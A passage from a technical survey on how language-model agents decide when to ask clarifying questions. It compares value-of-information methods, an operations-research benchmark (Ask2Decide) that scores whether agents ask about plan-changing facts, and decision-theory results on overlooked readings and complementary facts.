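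This shortcut works badly for answers that partly suit several readings. Suppose two readings are equally likely and a hedged answer scores 0.7 under both. If a corrected answer would score 1 and corrections carry no penalty, the formula gives the hedged answer a value of 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2, which is more than a perfect answer can score. The formula counts the reward for satisfying the user, then counts part of it again for satisfying her after a correction, which in this case makes the agent too willing to act.

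In the tests, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct Llama-3.1-8B. With the loose word limits, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 and users made 1.3 corrections, so total interruptions fell from 5.6 to 3.9. With the tightest limits, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total up to 2.2. With the loose limits, REIGN still asked 8.5 questions, and the entropy-threshold agent's questions rose from 3.9 to 9.9. Neither accounts for the fact that a correction could make a question unnecessary. REIGN's best setting reached slightly higher correctness than REVOIR's (0.577 against 0.569), but it needed 6.9 interruptions, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

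### Adjusting to the stakes

Dong and colleagues use a similar calculation but leave less to the model's imagination. They supply the possible readings and final actions, and limit the agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The model gives a probability for each reading, predicts the reply under each one, and gives new probabilities after each simulated reply. They tested the method on four tasks:

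- Guess which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for 1 point.
- Diagnose which of 15 conditions a patient has, for 10 points.
- Predict which of three flights a user will prefer, after seeing the user's choices in five earlier rounds.
- Buy the right product from a simulated online shop when the request lacks details such as size and colour.

They compared it with agents that stop asking when their confidence reaches 50, 70 or 90 percent, and with agents that ask a fixed number of questions. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. For each alternative, it gives the score of the best setting, which a designer could find only by testing. The first task in the table combines ten animal games with one diagnosis.

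| Task | Cost per question | Value of information | Best confidence threshold | Best fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 11.49 | 14.40 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 7.84 | 8.30 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Online shop | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Online shop | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

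The method clearly beat the thresholds on the first three tasks and roughly tied with them in the shop. Two conversations show why stakes matter. In an animal game, the agent with a 90 percent threshold kept asking until its seventeenth question, although its guess had been right since at least the eighth, when it was 55 percent confident. In a diagnosis, the same agent reached 90 percent confidence after nine questions, stopped, and named the wrong condition. The agent that calculated the value of each question stopped earlier in the animal game, but asked several more questions in the diagnosis and got it right.

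The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and diagnosis tasks, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question but lost by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, so it would have done better never to ask. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, which is worrying because the diagnoses had higher stakes.

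Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold. Somebody still has to decide how many points to deduct for each question and how many to award for a correct diagnosis. Those numbers have a clearer meaning than a threshold, but they aren't necessarily easier to get right.

### Choosing between tool calls

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al., 2025) narrows the problem by listing possible tool calls instead of free-text interpretations of the request. A tool call is an instruction to a program, such as "send a text", with slots for details like the number and the message. The paper's system, SAGE-Agent, checks what could go in each slot. If a user says "call Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex, only one of whom has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask. If the user wants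 to text Maya, who has two numbers, it may need to ask which one to use.

SAGE-Agent gives a tool call 1 point if it exactly matches what the user wanted and 0 otherwise. The value of a question is then the expected rise in the probability of making the right call. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table with four possible times and two possible seating areas. If all eight possible calls are equally likely, a guess has a one in eight chance of being right. Asking about the time raises the chance to one in two, so that question has a value of 3/8. Asking about the area raises it only to one in four, a value of 1/8, so the agent should ask about the time first.

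That order makes sense if the user cares equally about both details. But SAGE-Agent would give the seating question the same value even if she didn't care where she sat, because the call would still have to match exactly. It also treats the wrong table and the wrong evening as equally bad. And when a slot has a fixed set of options, it gives them equal probability, even if nearly everyone chooses the same one.

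To discourage repetition, the calculation subtracts a penalty from a question's score whenever the agent has already asked about the same slot. The first question about a slot has no penalty, so the score doesn't account for the burden of being asked. The agent stops asking when the best remaining score is small compared with the probability of its best call.

Suri and colleagues compared SAGE-Agent with other methods on simulated requests about documents, cars, shares, travel and files. On ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent got 59.7 percent of the tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. Prompting the model with the same information about the slots got 55.7 percent right with 2.56 questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, which chooses questions by information gain, got 45.6 percent right with 3.42 questions. But when the request already contained everything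 the agent needed, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task, about half as many as with the slot-aware prompt.

### Learning which questions are useful

Calculating the value of possible questions for each request takes many calls to a model. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask useful questions about software bugs. It asks all its questions at once, and a separate agent then tries to fix the bug.

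They first removed information from bug reports, which lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent over 700 trials. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the exact order isn't certain.

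CLARITI's training rewarded questions about the kinds of information that contributed most. It also rewarded questions that a user could probably answer, which a judge model assessed by checking whether the answer appeared in the original bug report. A user can usually answer "Can you share the error message?" but may not be able to answer "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" Two more rewards discouraged questions that the shortened report already answered and questions that would suit almost any bug. Rewarding successful repairs directly would have been simpler in principle, but the agent would have had to attempt whole repairs at every training step.

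| Source of questions | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, without the reward for answerability | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, without the reward for relevance | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| None, with the complete bug report | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 amounts to three of the test's 250 bugs. More importantly, it asked 41 percent fewer questions. Without the reward for answerability, asking questions barely helped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions clutter the text the agent works from. Even with all the rewards, only 37 percent of CLARITI's questions were answerable by this measure, about the same share as GPT-5's.

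CLARITI learns from many bugs what information tends to matter, whereas REVOIR estimates what matters for one request. A trained model takes much less compute to run, but it may ask for an error message even when the bug is obvious without one. What it learns to ask also depends on its training objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, which could teach it to ask about differences that don't affect the task.

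### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR, SAGE-Agent and the method of Dong and colleagues all value a question as if the agent would act immediately after the answer. This undervalues questions that help only in combination. The animal game is an extreme case. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess is right 1 percent of the time. A yes-or-no question that halves the list raises this to 2 percent, a gain of 0.01 points. If each question deducts 0.05 points, an agent that looks only one step ahead will guess without asking. But seven such questions would identify the animal, gaining 0.99 points for a total deduction of 0.35.

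With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05, Dong and colleagues' agent asked about 11 questions per animal before guessing and was right 74 percent of the time. In one published game, it estimated an early question's value at 0.26, but the correct one-step value would have been a few hundredths at most. Its estimates must have been much too high, which happened to make up for its short lookahead. The estimates may have been inflated because the model became overconfident after each simulated reply.

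The same overestimates may explain the losses when the penalty per question was high. At 0.20 points per question, asking seven questions loses 1.40 points, more than the animal is worth, so the agent should guess immediately. But an agent that values a question at 0.26 points will still ask it. The good results at low penalties are weaker evidence for the calculation than they seem, because a model with accurate probabilities might have done worse on the animals.

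On ADAPT, REVOIR may have stopped asking questions too soon. It asked roughly two, even though the penalty for each was only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that knew all the preferences satisfied about 10 percentage points more of them. Perhaps no single answer seemed likely to improve the meal, even though several together would have. REVOIR may also have failed to think of the right questions. It had to finish asking before it started cooking, so it couldn't ask about anything that came up along the way.

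### Simulated people and assumed costs

None of these experiments had real users answering the agent's questions. Language models played the users in the tests of REVOIR, SAGE-Agent and CLARITI, and Dong and colleagues didn't measure how people react to being asked. A simulated user is given the intended reading or the full bug report and replies immediately, while a real user may have forgotten the details or may change her mind when she sees the options.

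Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked some of their simulated user's decisions against human judgments. Nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases, mostly on answers that both accepted. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections than the simulated ones did. When people preferred one of two answers, their choice matched the automatic judge's in 41 of 57 comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether people would have replied to the clarifying questions as the simulator did, which matters more for estimating a question's value.

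In another test, the simulated user didn't answer a fifth of the agent's questions, giving replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR wasn't designed to anticipate such replies but still had the highest accuracy when its first answer was final. These replies waste a question without misleading the agent. The experiment didn't include confident wrong replies, which would be harder to handle because the agent would give more weight to the wrong reading.

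The penalties for asking questions are also assumptions. In REVOIR's question-answering tests, a short question carried no penalty, however busy the user was. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to the first question as to the tenth, although a person's patience may run out. They acknowledge that measuring the mental effort of answering is an open problem.

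## Testing whether agents ask about facts that change the plan

REVOIR and similar agents rely on a language model's guess about how much an answer will help, and nobody can check that guess against a correct figure. Some planning problems, such as delivery routes and staff rosters, do have a correct figure. A program called a solver can calculate whether a fact matters by finding the best plan with and without it. In November 2026, *From Questions to Decisions* used this method to build Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents ask about the facts that would change their plans.

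### Agent, operator and judge

In one task, the language model under test, called the *agent*, plans a morning's door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to minimise the total distance. It gets a short request and the organisation's records, such as addresses, distances and time windows, and it can run a solver. The *operator*, a person or a program, knows several facts about today that the records lack. One is that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00, not 11:40 as recorded. The *judge* is a program that scores the agent's plans against the true problem, including every hidden fact.

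The simulated operator answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" learns about the 10:00 deadline, but it learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" If a question covers more than three objects, the operator asks the agent to be more specific. Without this rule, an agent could collect every fact with one general question, and the test couldn't show whether it knew what to look for. But the rule also makes the test harder than many real conversations, because a dispatcher asked "Is anything unusual today?" would probably mention the early return.

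The operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent's instructions tell it that its first plan is the one that counts, so it should ask before it plans. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. The researchers score the first and last plans separately, because a rejection is a clue that something is different today.

The 43 tasks contain 235 hidden facts. In the eight easy tasks, the agent picks from six or seven plans listed in the records. In the eight medium tasks, such as assigning jobs or cutting steel bars, it has to write a small mathematical model. The eight hard tasks are routing and scheduling problems in which the importance of one fact depends on the others. The remaining 19 are larger, with many named flights, ships or clients. For two of these 19, the solver can't prove which plan is best, so the importance of each fact is known only within a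 range.

The researchers wrote the hidden facts themselves, or generated them from templates for the larger tasks. They considered five reasons records go wrong: unwritten rules, accidents, new information, system changes, and mistakes. They also checked that plans based on the records alone would fall short today. Tasks built this way can test whether an agent asks well, but they can't show how often ordinary records omit something important.

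### The loss from not knowing a fact

The judge gives each plan a *loss* between 0 and 1. A plan that nobody could carry out under today's conditions is *infeasible* and has a loss of 1. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. For example, routes totaling 110 km have a loss of 0.1 if the best possible routes total 100 km.

To label a hidden fact, the solver compares two versions of the problem, one without the fact and one with it. Every plan has a loss in each version. The fact's *regret* is

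Δ = min over plans x of max {loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact}.

This is the loss of the plan with the best worse case. The solver here applies this worst-case standard to one fact at a time, while Regan and Boutilier's agent applies it to a whole set of uncertain rewards.

Vehicle 1's deadline could be 10:00 or 11:40. The shortest routes for an 11:40 return are infeasible if the deadline is 10:00, so their worst-case loss is 1. The shortest routes for a 10:00 return are feasible either way, but they are 35.3 percent longer than necessary if the deadline is 11:40. Any other plan that meets the earlier deadline is at least as long, so the regret is 0.353.

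A loss is never negative, so the regret can be zero only if some plan has zero loss in both versions. That plan is optimal whether or not the fact holds, so an agent that already has it gains nothing by asking a clarifying question, however likely the fact is.

A fact can have zero regret even when it lowers profit. In the candy-blending task, the agent chooses a mix of ingredients to make the most profit, and the records have the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. At today's prices, the best blend earns $2,800. If the recorded glucose-syrup price were right and everything else were as it is today, the same blend would be best, and it would earn $3,250. Asking about the glucose-syrup price can't recover the $450 difference, so the regret is zero.

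If the old maltose price were right instead, a different blend would give the best profit, $5,110. Without asking, an agent that knows everything except this price can guarantee a profit within 9.3 percent of the best, but no closer, so the regret is 0.093. Someone labelling these facts by hand and looking only at profit would probably mark both prices as important.

How much a fact matters also depends on what else the agent knows, so the solver calculates two labels. *Standalone regret* applies to an agent that knows only the records, and *conditional regret* to one that also knows every other hidden fact. Vehicle 1's deadline has a standalone regret of 0.353 but a conditional regret of 0.007, so an agent that already knows the other hidden facts has little reason to ask about it. A 25-minute ride limit has a standalone regret of 0 and a conditional regret of 0.141, because it matters only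 in combination with other facts. The researchers call a fact *relevant* if either label is above zero.

Neither label accounts for probabilities. Suppose the agent, knowing only the records, assigns probability p to vehicle 1 having to be back by 10:00. The short routes then have an expected loss of p, and the safe ones an expected loss of 0.353 × (1 − p). Learning the deadline would remove the expected loss of whichever plan the agent would otherwise choose, so the answer is worth the smaller of the two losses. That is about 0.18 if p is 50 percent and 0.01 if p is 1 percent. The regret is an upper limit on the value of the answer, because a plan's average loss can't exceed its loss in the worse case. An agent with good reason to think an early return is very unlikely might therefore be right not to ask, but the benchmark would still count the deadline as a relevant fact that it missed.

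Even so, a solver's label reflects the value of a question more closely than the alternatives do. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents OR-Clarify, a set of 100 incomplete planning requests with 178 missing facts. It counts a fact if it can change the structure of the mathematical problem, such as its objective or constraints, and each fact has a severity label that human auditors checked. One of its examples of a substantive gap is whether unmet demand carries a penalty. But if a factory can profitably meet all its demand, the same production plan is best with or without the penalty. Conversely, a new price for maltose changes the best blend in the candy problem but not the problem's structure. OR-Clarify has no gaps of this sort because it leaves all the numbers visible.

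### Twins

An agent that asked about everything would learn many relevant facts, so counting those facts doesn't show whether it chose its questions well. Ask2Decide therefore includes 95 *twins*. A twin has the same form as a relevant fact but concerns a different object, and both of its regret labels are zero. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's deadline is a requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40. This sounds just as important as vehicle 1's deadline, but one set of routes is optimal whether or not it holds.

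An agent that asks about return times as a matter of routine will learn about both vehicles equally often. An agent that considers which delays or deadlines would disrupt its draft routes should ask about vehicle 1 more often than vehicle 2. The share of relevant facts an agent learns minus the share of twins it learns therefore measures how well it directs its questions.

Earlier experiments had weaker controls. When Pu and colleagues removed details from office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 74 percent of runs where the gap was outcome-critical and in 58 percent where it was benign. This may reflect some sensitivity to what matters, but the two kinds of gap may also differ in other ways, for instance if benign details are easier to guess. Twins remove most of these differences because they change numbers, availability, rules and objectives, just as relevant facts do, although not every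 relevant fact has its own twin.

An agent that ranked its questions by information gain would have no reason to avoid questions about facts that don't change its plan, because the answers would still give it new information. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) scores questions this way in a game where a player asks yes-or-no questions to locate ships on a hidden board.

An ideal agent would still ask about some twins. Before it asks, it doesn't know that vehicle 2's deadline is 10:40. If the deadline could just as easily be 9:30, the answer might well change the routes, so asking has positive value even though the actual answer turns out not to matter. For most facts, the solver compares only what the records contain with what is true today, so a zero label means that the operator's actual answer doesn't matter, even if other answers the agent could reasonably expect would.

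So it's unclear how large a gap between relevant facts and twins to expect from an agent that asks as well as possible. The researchers suggest building an agent that uses the solver to rank its questions by regret, which would help answer this, but they haven't tested one. Regan and Boutilier's rule is a precedent for the idea, as is a similar rule in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012).

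### First plans and corrections

The researchers tested four models, each with a simulated operator. Neither of the two American models was the best its developer could offer in late 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes Sol as nearly matching OpenAI's larger model, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price. Gemini 3.8 Flash, announced in September (Doshi and Popa, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*), belongs to Google's lower-cost line.

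The table gives averages over all 43 tasks. In the complete-information column, the agent received every hidden fact at the start and submitted a single plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible (%) | First plan optimal (%) | Loss of first plan | Loss with complete information | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
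| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the models had complete information, their plans were infeasible on 5 to 28 percent of tasks, compared with 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask for hidden facts. GPT-6.1 Sol could solve almost all of the problems when it had all the facts. For every model, the hidden facts added more to the loss than difficulties with modelling and solving did.

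Rejections helped a great deal, even when the agent had asked almost nothing. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. The other three models started with very different losses and ended with nearly equal ones. Scoring only the final plans would not have shown most of the difference in how they asked questions. But if a person can reject a plan with little effort before anyone carries it out, the final plan is the one that matters to her.

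The next table shows the share of relevant facts and the share of twins that each model learned before it submitted its first plan. "Learned" includes facts that the operator volunteered, while "asked about" includes only facts that the agent's questions targeted.

| Model | Relevant facts learned (%) | Twins learned (%) | Difference (points) | Relevant facts asked about (%) | Twins asked about (%) | Difference (points) |
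|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 41 | 11 | 39 | 27 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39 | 32 | 7 | 36 | 31 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 | 38 | 5 | 36 | 29 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. This preference for relevant facts is small, and its exact size is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, with a single random seed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95 percent interval is 42 to 63 percent for relevant facts and 30 to 53 percent for twins. Because both figures come from the same tasks, the overlap doesn't mean that the difference is due to chance. However, the true difference could be much larger or smaller than the observed 11 points.

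The share of relevant facts is also a crude measure because it counts every relevant fact equally, even though conditional regret ranges from 0.0032 for one fact in a warehouse task to 0.836. An agent that asked only about a high-regret fact would get no more credit than one that asked only about a low-regret fact. The benchmark doesn't penalize questions either, so an agent has no reason to avoid asking about minor facts within the limit of 15 messages.

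### Large tasks

On the 17 larger tasks with proven optimal plans, the preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins. The figures were 31 and 33 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 26 and 27 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the researchers counted only facts the agents had asked about, the two shares still differed by no more than 4 percentage points.

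The overall averages therefore mix two quite different results. For GPT-6.1 Sol, they imply that it learned about 62 percent of the relevant facts and 42 percent of the twins on the other 26 tasks, almost all of them small. That is a clear preference, which "only slightly more often" understates. But 24 of the 43 tasks are small, textbook-size ones, and a benchmark with more large tasks would have produced a worse average.

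On the large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's loss was 0.88 when it had to ask for missing facts and 0.07 when it had complete information, so poor planning doesn't explain the failure. Neither does a lack of questions, since it asked 11.2 per task, compared with 8.3 on the medium tasks and 3.3 on the easy ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a less clear case, because its loss on the large tasks was 0.59 even when it had every fact.

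One plausible explanation is the number of objects. With two vehicles, an agent can ask about both, or see from its draft routes which one has time to spare. With dozens of flights, any of which might be late, it has to work out which delays would force a different plan, then use a limited number of messages to find out whether those delays have happened. The agents could have used their solver to identify the delays that matter, by changing one number at a time and checking whether the best plan changed. Feedback helped little on these tasks, and all four models still had losses between 0.77 and 0.82 after revisions.

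### How people answer

Before testing the four models, the researchers had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. The planning agent was always DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The participants weren't dispatchers or nurses, so the researchers gave them the hidden facts in writing, a check on whether each plan would work, and an optional tool that pointed out which fact a question concerned. The participants answered the agent's questions in their own words and accepted or rejected its plans.

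The researchers compared the 321 replies from people with those of a default operator, a language model given the facts and the rules in a single prompt. They also used the people's replies to build CalOp, a simulated operator that imitates people more closely. For each reply, CalOp picks a type of reaction and a length based on how often people chose them, then a language model chooses which facts to disclose and writes the message. The last two rows of the table give the planning agent's results on the same 22 tasks.

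| | People | Default operator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that leave out the correcting fact (%) | 43 | 7 | 48 |
| Final plans feasible (%) | 91.5 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| Final plans optimal (%) | 81.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 |

The third row matters most for agents that act first and rely on corrections. People often replied to a wrong plan by rejecting it or giving a hint, without stating the fact that would have fixed it. The default operator nearly always supplied that fact. An agent that estimates the value of a correction by simulating a user, as REVOIR does, may therefore overestimate how much help it will get.

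The agent's first plan was infeasible more often with the default simulated operator (48.5 percent of runs) than with people (32.9 percent of sessions). After revisions, plans were infeasible slightly less often with the simulated operator (6.1 percent) than with people (7.6 percent).

That raises a doubt about the main results, which are based on first plans made with CalOp. When the researchers checked whether agents do about as well with CalOp as with people, they compared final plans, so CalOp might still make first plans look worse than they would be with people, as the default operator did. The comparison of replies isn't fully independent, because half of the 321 replies came from the nine participants whose behaviour the researchers used to develop CalOp.

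The choice of operator can't explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash plans so much worse when it has to ask for facts than when it is given them, at least on the smaller tasks. On the 24 easy, medium and hard tasks, when it had to ask, its first plan was infeasible 14 times with the default operator and 16 times with CalOp. When either operator gave it all the facts in the first message, its first plan was infeasible only once or twice.

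Studies of customer service also find that simulated users distort results, though not always in the same direction. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, who volunteered more details and complained less. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Their simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones.

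## When a question that looks worthless should still be asked

Ask2Decide was built with every hidden fact known, so its solver could calculate which ones mattered. An agent in ordinary use has to judge a question's value from its own list of readings, actions, utilities and later decisions. If that list leaves something out, the agent can correctly prove that a question is worthless for the problem it listed, even though the question might help with the person's actual problem.

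### Readings and actions missing from the list

When the manager asked for "last year's sales figures", the agent thought of the calendar year and the financial year, and sent a table for each. If she meant either one, asking would have gained nothing. But she may have wanted the figures as first published, before the accountants corrected an error, and neither table contains those. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that she meant something the agent hadn't thought of. If she did, both tables score 0 and the right one would score 10, so asking a question whose answer revealed this meaning would raise the expected score by 0.5 points.

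"Calendar year or financial year?" might not reveal it, because she may pick the closer option. "What will you use the figures for?" is more likely to reveal it. Dong and colleagues' method doesn't allow that question, because it is limited to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But a question can also be too open. *Asking What Matters* points out that "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives people little guidance about what the agent needs.

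An agent can also identify the right possible readings of a request but miss the best action. Both readings of "morning" led to the 9:15 flight. But if a colleague is driving to London that day with an empty seat, the car might suit the woman better under both readings. The agent wouldn't learn about the car by asking what she meant by "morning".

*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) compares the value of information with the gain from considering a possibility that one had overlooked. Suppose a man asks an agent for a contract and is equally likely to need it in English or in French. A finished version scores 2 in the right language and 0 in the wrong one. If the agent has time to finish only one version, its expected score is 1 whether or not it thinks of French, and asking which language he needs raises it to 2. If the agent can produce both versions with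 no extra effort, thinking of French raises the expected score from 1 to 2, and asking adds nothing. In Quiggin's model, the two gains add up to the same total, here 1 point, as long as the best possible score in each case stays the same.

In Quiggin's model, overlooking a reading does the most harm when one action covers every reading, which is also when a question looks least valuable. This result assumes that the decision maker ignores the second case completely. In the same example, a decision maker who considers only actions that do equally well in both cases gains nothing by becoming aware of the difference.

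One reply is that missing readings are no exception to the theorem, because an agent that assigns a 5 percent probability to "something else" will calculate a positive value for an open question. But the agent needs a basis for that 5 percent, and it can't score its actions under a reading it hasn't imagined. It could keep a record of how often people's answers fit none of its readings, and how much harm missing the right reading would have done. Its own samples are a poor guide because a model can settle on the same reading every time (semantic collapse).

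Training may also help an agent notice what people leave out. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a small model for recovering them by asking a simulated user. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match reference images more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. The researchers weighted each detail by importance, but the weights hardly changed the scores, so the results are better evidence that the model recovers missing details than that it can tell which matter most.

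Learning of a new possibility can also lead to a worse choice. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for a single decision maker who is unaware of some events, even one with correct beliefs about everything else. This can happen when the decision maker misinterprets what it means to have become aware of something.

### Facts that matter only together

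Suppose an agent has to merge the customer lists of two offices. Each office uses either an old or a new system to number its customers, with even odds and independently of the other office. A direct merge scores 1 if both offices use the same system and −1 if they don't. Matching customers by name is slower but always works, and scores 0.2.

Without asking, the agent should match by name, which scores 0.2, because the direct merge has an expected score of 0. If it learns only which system the first office uses, the odds of a match are still even and matching by name is still best, so the answer adds nothing. The same is true of the second office's answer alone. With both answers, the agent can merge directly when the systems match and match by name when they don't, which raises the expected score by 0.4, to (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6. If each question lowers the score by 0.1, the agent should still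 ask both, but it won't ask either if it evaluates them one at a time.

The dinner that depended on when Sam and the woman finished work has this structure, and so do the Ask2Decide facts that have only conditional regret. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses two facts of this kind to show that measuring information gain about the match fails in the same way.

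Sometimes one better question solves the problem. If somebody at head office knows both systems, asking them "Do the two offices number customers the same way?" is worth the full 0.4.

Less extreme combinations are common. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. The temperature and the dew point are each of little help alone in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close, so knowing one makes the other more useful. By contrast, a barometer reading is less useful to someone who has already looked at the clouds, and vice versa.

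Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that if no answer from one source would change the best action, consulting it never lowers the value of a second source and may raise it. Their example has three possible states and a safe action that is best unless the agent becomes fairly sure of the first or second state. One source gives a hint about the first state, and another gives a hint about the second. At one starting belief, the first source is worth 0 and the second is worth 3/44. After the agent consults the first, the second is worth 15/176, a quarter more, because ruling out the first state makes a hint about the second more decisive.

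At another starting belief, each source is worth 2.5 on its own, but once the agent has one, the other is worth only 3/32. Both sources inform the same choice between two actions, and either one nearly settles it. The theorem assumes that the set of actions is finite and that updated beliefs average to the starting belief. It doesn't justify asking every question that looks worthless. In the first case, the source that looks worthless adds 3/176, about 0.02 points, in a problem where actions score up to 12.

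An agent can find out when it is safe to value one question at a time. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) studies a program that can run simulations before it chooses an action, where each simulation subtracts a fixed amount from the program's utility. The same mathematics applies to questions. The paper proves that if looking one step ahead favours another question, the best long-term plan also asks one. But the best plan may ask a question even when looking one step ahead favours stopping, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early but never too late, provided its estimates are right. Stopping is right if the one-step rule would also stop after every sequence of answers that could follow. The merger fails this test because the second question is worth 0.4 after the first answer, so the rule would continue.

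Hay and colleagues also prove that an agent following the best plan asks, on average, no more questions than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one question. If perfect information is worth less than the cost of one question, the agent can act without asking, no matter how useful the answers might be in combination.

Looking ahead properly is hard. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* proves that choosing the best set of observations is intractable even in fairly simple networks of facts. But an assistant usually has only a few candidate questions, and five questions make only ten pairs to compare. Lookahead also seems to matter most at the start of a conversation. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) simulated an animal-guessing game with GPT-5 as the player. As the game went on, the question with the most immediate information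 gain was more often also the best choice over several questions, though not always.

### Answers that serve later decisions

If the 9:15 flight has only middle seats left, asking the woman whether she prefers the window or the aisle won't help with today's booking, but her answer could improve every later one.

De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows when an extra decision is sure to have this effect. Suppose two decision problems depend on the same unknown. Every possible source of information is worth at least as much in the first problem as in the second if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus another, separate problem. "Separate" means that the choice in one problem doesn't restrict the choice in the other, and that the person's total utility is the sum of the utilities from each.

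The proof treats the value of acting as a function of the agent's belief. This function is always convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight, and its curvature determines how much information is worth. All information is worth at least as much in one problem as in another exactly when the first problem's function minus the second's is also convex. De Lara shows that any such difference is the value function of some decision problem, which is the problem to add.

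Suppose the manager also wants the agent to put last year's sales on a slide with room for one number. The right number scores 10 and the wrong one 0, and the agent is 60 percent sure that she means the calendar year. Asking which year she means is worth 0 for the tables, because the agent can send both, and 4 for the slide, so it is worth 4 in total. The total is zero only if the answer is worthless for every task.

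Adding an *option* to one task is different from adding another task. If the slide had room for both numbers, the agent could include both, and the question's value would fall from 4 to 0. De Lara notes that adding options has no consistent effect on the value of information.

Real decisions are often linked. If the two tasks share a budget, or today's choice limits tomorrow's, you can't simply add the values. Attitudes to risk matter too. Answers that inform different decisions can be ranked by their gain in expected utility or by what a person would pay for them. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that the two rankings always agree only if utility is linear in money.

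Even when an answer would help with a later decision, the agent can often wait until that decision to ask, as with Alice and the red-eye flights. Hay and colleagues tested a similar policy in a program that plays the board game Go. The program estimated how much another simulation would help with the current move alone, stopped when the benefit was very small, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of games against a standard method, although some of that advantage came from choosing simulations better. An assistant could similarly hold back questions that would help little now, so that the person has more patience for later ones.

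### When to ask during a long task

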